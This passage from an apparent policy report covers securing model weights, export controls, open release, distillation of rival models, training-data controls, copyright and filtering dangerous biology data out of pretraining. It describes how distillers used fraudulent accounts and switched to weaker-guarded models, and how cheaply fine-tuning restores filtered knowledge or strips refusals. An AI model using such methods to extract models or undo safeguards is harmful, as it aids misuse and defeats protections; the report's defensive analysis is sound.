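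Secrecy can harm safety too. Buck and Anders think the most important thing outsiders cannot see is how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try. Independent researchers cannot check or improve methods they cannot see. In a similar debate over computer security, companies warned that disclosure would weaken their incentive to innovate, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that the trend towards openness does not appear to have crippled the industry.

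There is still a reasonable case for guarding a few methods. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two changes produced most of a decade's progress, so a laboratory could protect its most valuable ideas and publish nearly everything else. A future method might let a small cluster train a model that now needs a large cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Keeping such a method secret for even six months could give governments time to prepare, and those months would matter more if AI systems were speeding up research.

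It is hard to recognise an important method in time to control it. In small experiments the transformer looked like a useful improvement, and its full advantage appeared only at scale. An export official reading the 2017 paper would have had no reason to stop it, and Google, which had the chips to test the method at scale, published it. Large laboratories are better placed than any licensing office to judge which methods matter, and they already have a commercial reason to keep their most efficient ones secret. They have less reason to publish their safety methods, but a government could push them to do so. Safety methods cannot always be separated from methods that improve capability, because companies train models to be capable and to behave well in the same late stages, and a full account of one may reveal part of the other.

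## Can trained models be kept from being copied?

A finished model is a file that someone can copy within hours, gaining the benefit of the chips, training text and labour used to build it. Export controls and trade secrets can make a model harder to build, but they do little to protect a finished one.

A company can keep a model's weights to itself and sell only the use of the model, through a website or a programming interface (API) that lets customers' software send it requests. The model's abilities can still spread if someone steals the weights, the company publishes them, or a rival trains its own model on the original's answers.

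### Stealing the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a team led by Sella Nevo at the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers working alone | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
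| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require the precautions that any well-run technology company takes. The higher ones require a company to keep the weights on a few isolated machines, give very few employees access to them, and encrypt the weights even while the model is running. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

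In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security measures with its Claude Opus 4 model, meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim it could stop the most capable states or an employee working for one, so its claim was close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 4 for a future model that could fully automate AI research. Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account of its own defences or Google DeepMind's goal for later, partly because a detailed description would help an attacker.

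One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying out DeepSeek-V3's 700 gigabytes would take 65 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Such a limit need not disrupt the service, since a long written answer is only a few kilobytes.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the files publicly. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it required no break-in. Meta could not get the files back. Every partner or data centre that receives a copy of a model increases the number of people who could leak it.

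### The US export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control written for model weights. The control, classified as ECCN 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, with exceptions for firms from close allies. The control did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open one, since withholding those would achieve nothing.

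The government never enforced the control, but the classification remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed it, according to Morrison Foerster.

The control would mainly have regulated where American companies could install their best models, for example in a foreign data centre close to their customers, and how well they had to guard them there. It would not have stopped theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement. Companies now make most decisions about location and security themselves. They have strong commercial reasons to protect the weights, but a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign military steals a dangerous model, so it may spend less on security than a government would want.

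### Open release

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came close to the best American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives it 158 points on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 tests, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September 2023, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points.

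The American government reacted within days. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable. By then anyone could download K3. Sanctions might hurt Moonshot or discourage it from publishing its next model, but they would not delete existing copies of K3.

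Users of an open-weight model still need hardware to run it. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight H100s each can hold the model. The 16 chips would cost about $480,000. That price excludes most individuals but very few companies, criminal groups or governments, and those who can't afford to buy the chips can rent them.

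Users can also train a published model further after its release, including to remove its refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer has no list of users to warn and no account to close. Nobody can count the copies running on private machines, so it is hard to check the claim, repeated by Fedasiuk, that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads.

Governments can still restrict who uses a published model, beginning with their own departments. In October 2026, U.S. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) also describes a Senate proposal for the Defense Department that extends to "derivative models", including those distilled from Chinese ones. Neither had become law by mid-October.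 Such rules can keep a model out of military systems, but a contractor who builds on a renamed copy may be hard to catch.

The case for open release is partly about price. Many American software developers already rely on Chinese open models and would have to pay more without them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for running these models, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are better value. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that requiring licenses for open models would go against the free-market principles behind American innovation. Open models also let hospitals analyze patients' records without sending them to another company, and let independent researchers examine the weights for faults they could not find by using a model through a website.

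Users of open models also don't depend on the developer or its government for continued access. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. A business that had downloaded an open model such as Kimi K2 could have kept using it.

Whether these benefits justify release depends on what the model can do. They are probably worth the loss of control if the model helps programmers and adds little to a criminal's abilities, but they would not be if it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer has to find out which kind of model it has before publishing, because nobody can undo a release. China's draft technology controls would require a licence at that point, though officials plan to grant it automatically.

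### How distillation works

A developer can distil a rival's model (the "teacher") into its own (the "student") without obtaining the teacher's weights. The developer writes a large set of questions or tasks and collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It throws out bad answers, such as code that fails when run. Then it trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as a model learns from any other text. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades for reinforcement learning.

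Distillation saves work because the developer pays once for an expensive answer and can reuse it many times. In a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

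Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself. American companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Fedasiuk notes that they also distil Chinese open-weight models. The dispute is over distilling a model without its developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing systems, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

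### What the American disclosures count

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee.

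In June Anthropic told lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Its threat report for September, Anthropic (2026), gave larger figures for several developers. The periods differ, so a daily average makes them easier to compare:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
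| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the increase since February may come from better detection. The totals also include exchanges that did not become training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used Claude to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude for ordinary engineering.

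Even the largest total is small compared with the amount of text used in pretraining. If each of Alibaba's exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the 15.5 trillion used for Kimi K2. But the answers are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, and developers use them in later, shorter stages of training.

US agencies went further than Anthropic. In a joint advisory dated 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. They called it the "core" of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government likely knew about it. They said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi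 K3.

The advisory has some problems with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But its list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and most of the others are also newer than the original R1, which was released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not say so. The list for Moonshot includes a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how any particular model was made, but they do not disprove its main allegation, which several companies support.

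### The Chinese response

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, after the American accusations, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to hold back its models (Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

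The Chinese government promotes distillation. In January, eight agencies published a policy package that supports it as a way to get AI into factories, where small, cheap models are useful. According to AsiaOne, Chinese government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models in particular.

At least one large Chinese company, ByteDance, seems to have avoided distilling rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic has accused. But it has far more computing power than most Chinese developers, so we can't tell from its experience how a smaller one would manage without distillation.

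### How much ability distillation adds

Nobody outside the companies has measured how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions for fraudulent access, attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

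The timing fits Fedasiuk's view better than the official's. SCSP estimate that the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the large campaigns of 2026. But Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing. SCSP also caution that one cannot tell from benchmark scores whether gains came from distillation or a company's own engineering.

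Small experiments give a better idea of what distillation can add. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used answers from three commercial American models to train a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion parameters. On simple arithmetic word problems, the Llama model scored 3% after training on final answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the commercial models' reasoning as well. On harder competition problems, the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12 and 16%. Part of the large gain on the word problems probably came from practice in setting out an answer, because Meta's own tuned version of the same model scores above 70% on that test.

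*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested a different method, in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them. In all 27 comparisons, the student's success rate with one attempt after training was lower than its success rate with many attempts before training. Most of the gain came from problems the student could already solve some of the time. The smallest students remained furthest behind the teacher.

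These students had a tiny fraction of the parameters of a model like Kimi K3, and a large student may learn more. But the results suggest that a developer needs a capable model of its own before distillation helps much, and making one takes chips, data and skill. The newsletter Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged", meaning distillation helps much more with some abilities than with others.

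The timing also limits how much of Kimi K3's ability could have come from Fable 5. Fable was still one of Anthropic's newest models when the government cut off access to it on 12 June. It became available again on 1 July, and people in Washington were already arguing about K3 by 20 July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only late in K3's development. Data collected from older Claude models may have contributed earlier.

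### Detecting and blocking distillation

Anthropic's main defence is to protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful to a distiller than the final answer. Claude now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since the end of August 2026, the company has also stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning. Automated classifiers look for attempts to extract the full reasoning, and accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits and then bans.

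Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers were collecting fell by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true drop may be smaller.

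Cutting a rival's data by 90% also does not necessarily cut what it learns by 90%. In Anthropic's own test, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries that hid the full reasoning solved 71.8%, or 8.6 points less (许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). If Alibaba's exchanges had fallen by 90%, about 15 million would have remained, nearly as many as the total for all three laboratories in the February disclosure.

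Some evidence suggests that the defences slow rivals down. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an anonymous source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same source expected the new limits on rented chips to push the release into 2027. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but this source is familiar with Z.AI, whereas most other evidence comes from companies trying to prevent distillation.

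The defences can burden honest customers. Anthropic warned developers that they might have to change programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation. The company says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, but it now charges for blocked requests. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who were paying for trillions of tokens. A company with fewer customers might decide it could not afford to do the same.

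As another defence, the US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers make worse training data. A distiller would find this harder to notice than a ban, but so would an innocent customer, who would be paying for worse answers.

### Customer checks, shared information and sanctions

Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and bans those who fail. Customer checks have limited reach because distillers are only one part of a large grey market. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and resellers sell access at 70 to 90% below official prices, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to developers, who may then never need accounts of their own. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI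 company, bought such records.

A distiller that can't copy one model can switch to another that is less well protected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract Fable's skill at finding security flaws before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu turned to another American company's best model and an older Claude model, which it judged less well protected. Developers and cloud providers can make switching harder by warning each other about the accounts they ban, but the difficulty of distillation still depends on how well the least protected good model is defended.

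Sanctions would penalise a company for what it has already taken. Anthropic suggested sanctions in June, noting that Alibaba could lose its New York stock listing and American operations. Fedasiuk would sanction laboratories for large-scale fraud but not for ordinary distillation. That distinction is sensible, because a ban on distillation would be unenforceable and would also apply to American developers.

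In mid-June the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October it had still listed no company for distillation. A threat loses some of its force when the government keeps postponing it, though the November rule on rented chips shows that the administration will sometimes risk retaliation.

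### Holding a model back

A developer can prevent distillation altogether by not offering the model to anyone. The US government came close to imposing this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Kahn, 2026), including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

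Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Earlier controls covered chips and, nominally, weights. This order restricted who could query a model, even though the weights never left Anthropic's computers. Fortune (2026) reported that the government lifted it on 30 June after working with Anthropic on what the Commerce Secretary called the model's "alignment" with US interests. Fable returned the next day.

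Uren thinks the order probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping all other use. Anthropic lost sales because its best models were unavailable for nineteen days, which also gave foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier whose service the US government could not cut off.

A limited release is less drastic. The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to DW. A company can watch a few hundred known customers much more closely than millions of anonymous ones. The partners can also use the model for urgent work, such as repairing software, before rivals can start copying it. But the chosen partners gain an advantage over their competitors, and the developer earns less money to fund its next model.

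Keeping a model internal does not protect its weights from theft. The company's staff still use the model, and the weights still sit on machines that an intruder or a disloyal employee might reach. Rivals who cannot pay to use the model also have more reason to steal it. A company therefore needs better security for its strongest model if it keeps the model internal than if it sells access to it.

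## Can training data be controlled?

The answers that distillers collect from a rival's model are only one kind of training data. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), divides a developer's data needs by stage of training. Pretraining takes trillions of tokens of raw text. Fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, takes millions of selected examples. Reinforcement learning takes millions of tasks with known solutions, or practice environments. A practice environment is a program in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a website, and receives a score.

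### Who holds the data

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Can the owner withhold it? | Can the owner recall a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who has downloaded it | Only from future collectors | No |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, news agencies, online forums | Yes, unless pirated copies exist | A contract can require deletion, but checking is hard |
| Personal and state-held records | Hospitals, banks, online platforms, governments | Yes | No |
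| Expert-made examples and practice environments | AI developers and their suppliers | Yes | Examples, no; a supplier can switch off an environment it hosts |
| Text generated by models | Whoever requested it | The model's owner can refuse further requests | No |

General web text is a poor target for control because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and copies of it are everywhere. The non-profit Common Crawl has been collecting web pages since 2008 and gives them away, so an export ban on web text would come years too late. The company Hugging Face used these pages to build FineWeb, a free dataset of about 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

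Website owners can still block new data collection, and Chinese sites do so more effectively than American ones. ARI notes that many Chinese sites refuse visitors from abroad or require a Chinese phone number linked to an identity document. American sites that try to keep collectors out usually block all automated ones, whatever country they come from. ARI also counts China's billion internet users and its surveillance cameras as advantages for China, and the worldwide reach of platforms such as YouTube as an advantage for the United States. It does not measure how much any of these advantages improves a model, and street-camera footage probably does little to improve one that writes code.

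Expert-made data is easier to control because the datasets are small and expensive, and the supplier knows who is buying. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms are selling such data to Chinese laboratories, whose models benefit from it. Dagher argues that the US government could stop the sales under existing law. The laboratories would keep the data they had already bought, but losing a supplier could still hurt them because developers need new tasks as their models master the old ones.

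### Is human text running out?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allowed for quality and for training on the same text more than once. If training runs kept growing as they had been, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter shows how quickly the demand for text grows. Combined with the usual formula for training compute, it gives:

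training FLOP ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would therefore need about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of text. A run with 100 times as much compute would need ten times as much text, about 400 trillion tokens, which is more than the estimated stock. If training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2024, runs would reach that size in about three years.

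This is only a rough guide. Some of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, which needs little new text. But developers often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Good text is also scarcer than text in general. When Hugging Face selected FineWeb's more educational pages, it kept only 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

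Developers have responded partly by generating text, for example by having a model rewrite good sources in different words. Moonshot AI tested this method while developing Kimi K2. A model trained once on ten rewritten versions of each text answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original. Rewriting helped the model learn facts that people had already written down, but it did not add new ones.

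Developers can rely more on generated data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and the developer trains on the ones that pass. The supply of data then depends mainly on enough compute and good problems. Legal opinions and medical diagnoses are much harder to check automatically, so developers still pay experts to write examples and grade answers in those fields.

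Researchers have also warned of "model collapse". In experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, each new model was trained on the previous one's output, and quality fell as rare words and ideas disappeared. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevented the decline, and developers have good reason to keep it. The shortage of text has not stopped progress so far, but outsiders cannot tell how much generated text has made up for it, because the leading American developers do not publish the makeup of their training data.

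### Laws on moving data abroad

The US rule closest to an export control on data is the Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), in force since 8 April 2025. It prohibits some transactions, and restricts others, that would give six "countries of concern", including China, access to government-related data or to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. The threshold for "bulk" is lower for more sensitive data: more than 10,000 people for health records, 1,000 devices for precise locations, and 100 people for genomes.

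An American company may not sell such data to a Chinese buyer, but it may hire a Chinese contractor or accept a Chinese investor if it follows security requirements. The rule can also cover trained models. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* includes an example from the regulation in which the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk personal data. If the chatbot can reproduce that data, licensing it to the parent company can count as selling the data.

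The rule's main purpose is to keep foreign governments from using these records for spying, cyberattacks and influence campaigns. But *Myth Busters*, by the lawyers Cooper and Lalwani (2025), also lists preventing adversaries from using the data to "enhance artificial intelligence capabilities" among the rule's purposes. AI was therefore one of the concerns, although the rule is badly suited to limiting AI in general. It excludes lawfully public data and trade secrets that do not concern individuals, so it does not cover web text or most of the expert-made examples that Dagher wants to protect. It could matter more for a medical model that needs thousands of patients' scans or genomes.

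China's controls on outgoing data are broader. Its Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021. The internet regulator relaxed the rules in March 2024, but a company still needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data", personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. ARI describes important data as information that could affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The laws were meant to protect state security and citizens' privacy, and they apply whether or not the recipient works on AI.

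They have nevertheless obstructed at least one AI developer. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send video from its cars out of the country for training, and that the US government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla instead trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. These filled some of the gap, though Musk did not say how well they replaced footage from Tesla's own cars.

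### Copyright as a lever

Copyright law exists to protect authors' control of their work and their income from it. A court can order a company to stop copying or to pay damages, so copyright could also restrict which data a developer uses. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use but that its building of a library of pirated books was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. A second federal judge ruled for Meta that month in a similar case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both decisions depended on the evidence in those cases, so neither settles the question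 for other developers.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and a judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. At a typical 130,000 tokens a book, these books would make up less than half a percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw a model. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy second-hand copies of the same books and scan them, for far less than $3,000 each.

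The first American appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite conclusion, on different facts. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using its summaries of court decisions to train a rival search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected Ross's fair-use defence on 29 September 2026. The court found 2,243 of the summaries original enough for protection, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). The judges stressed that Ross's product did not generate text, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Lawyers still expect authors and publishers to try the court's reasoning in lawsuits against chatbot makers.

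Copyright has so far been a greater danger to small companies than to the developers of the most capable models. Ross shut its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal, while Anthropic paid a record settlement and kept growing. Copyright also affects American companies more than Chinese ones. ARI counted at least 47 copyright suits over training data in the United States in 2025 and about five in China. It expects the Communist Party's priorities to prevail in China if they conflict with the law. Stricter American rulings might help authors, but they would do little to slow Chinese developers and could leave them with better data than their American rivals.

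### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also leave dangerous data out of its own model's training. Few users need a chatbot that can explain how to make a virus more transmissible, and a model trained without material on the subject is harder to misuse. Leaving out this data matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove any refusals the developer added after training.

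In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the documents used in pretraining. With the milder filter, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

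The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that are closely related to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

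Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models remained substantially resistant for up to 10,000 steps. Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, so a business that adapts a filtered model for its own use is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

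Filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could cut a medical passage from a page and keep the rest.

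They measured the loss by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need 7,000 times less to match their largest filtered model, compared with about 30 times less when they removed whole documents. The largest model filtered the first way scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although filtering could have made this harder by leaving them unable to recognise such questions.

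### How cheaply an attacker can restore it

Ten thousand steps of retraining is a lot compared with other safeguards, but not expensive. By the usual formula, retraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. One Nvidia H200 running at 40% of its top speed could do this in about nine hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

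Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone might also use them to help design a dangerous virus. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They compared the models' predictions with laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

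| Change in rank correlation | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the unfiltered model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| The same growth with viral proteins removed | +0.071 | +0.231 |

Filtering therefore removed most of the larger model's gain on viruses and almost none of its gain elsewhere. But most of the effect on viruses came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On nine sets of measurements for the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018. An average across all viruses can hide how little filtering affects a model's performance on a virus that could cause a pandemic.

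The team then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest recovered its lost performance after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, and if it kept rising in proportion, a model 100 times larger would cost about $8,000 to retrain. This estimate extrapolates from small models of one kind, but the cost would have to rise far faster to stop a well-funded group.

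An earlier experiment, by a team that included two of the same researchers, suggests that the filtering used for Evo 2, an openly released model of DNA, has the same weakness. Its makers left out viruses that infect complex organisms, including people, from its training data. After the team trained it on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity.

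The value of a filter also depends on whether other developers filter their data. An attacker can switch from a filtered open model to one trained on unfiltered data, though outsiders have few ways to tell which models those are. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

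### Tiered access to biological data

Compute is a minor obstacle to reversing a filter, so protection depends on whether an attacker can get the missing data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling it at the source. Their scheme sorts data on pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
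|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How potentially pandemic animal viruses move between hosts | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, severe or able to evade immunity | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
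| 4 | Altered variants of potentially pandemic viruses that are worse in these ways | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers send their program to the data, and only checked results leave. OpenSAFELY already does this for health records in England. For AI, the operator could let scientists train a model inside the environment but stop them from taking the weights out. Large training runs would need expensive secure computing, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories can afford.

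The proposal would also have an independent Pathogen Data Board write the rules, because the main American funder of biology would otherwise oversee its own grantees. The rules would cover private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers have waited months for committees to grant access to human genetic data, often with no way to appeal, so the proposal includes fixed deadlines and an appeals process. It would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing could save lives.

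The scheme covers only newly created data. The viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues removed and restored came from a public database, and nobody can recall the existing copies. Level 1 controls would therefore do little to restrict data on known viruses. Controls at Levels 3 and 4 have a better chance of working, because much of the most sensitive data may come from experiments not yet done.

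Someone could still repeat the experiments, but they would need the virus, a suitable laboratory and skilled people, and would risk infection. These obstacles would stop many more attackers than an $80 computing bill would, but not a government with its own weapons programme. A laboratory in a country without similar rules could also publish equivalent results, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues say every country with major biology laboratories needs to adopt the scheme.

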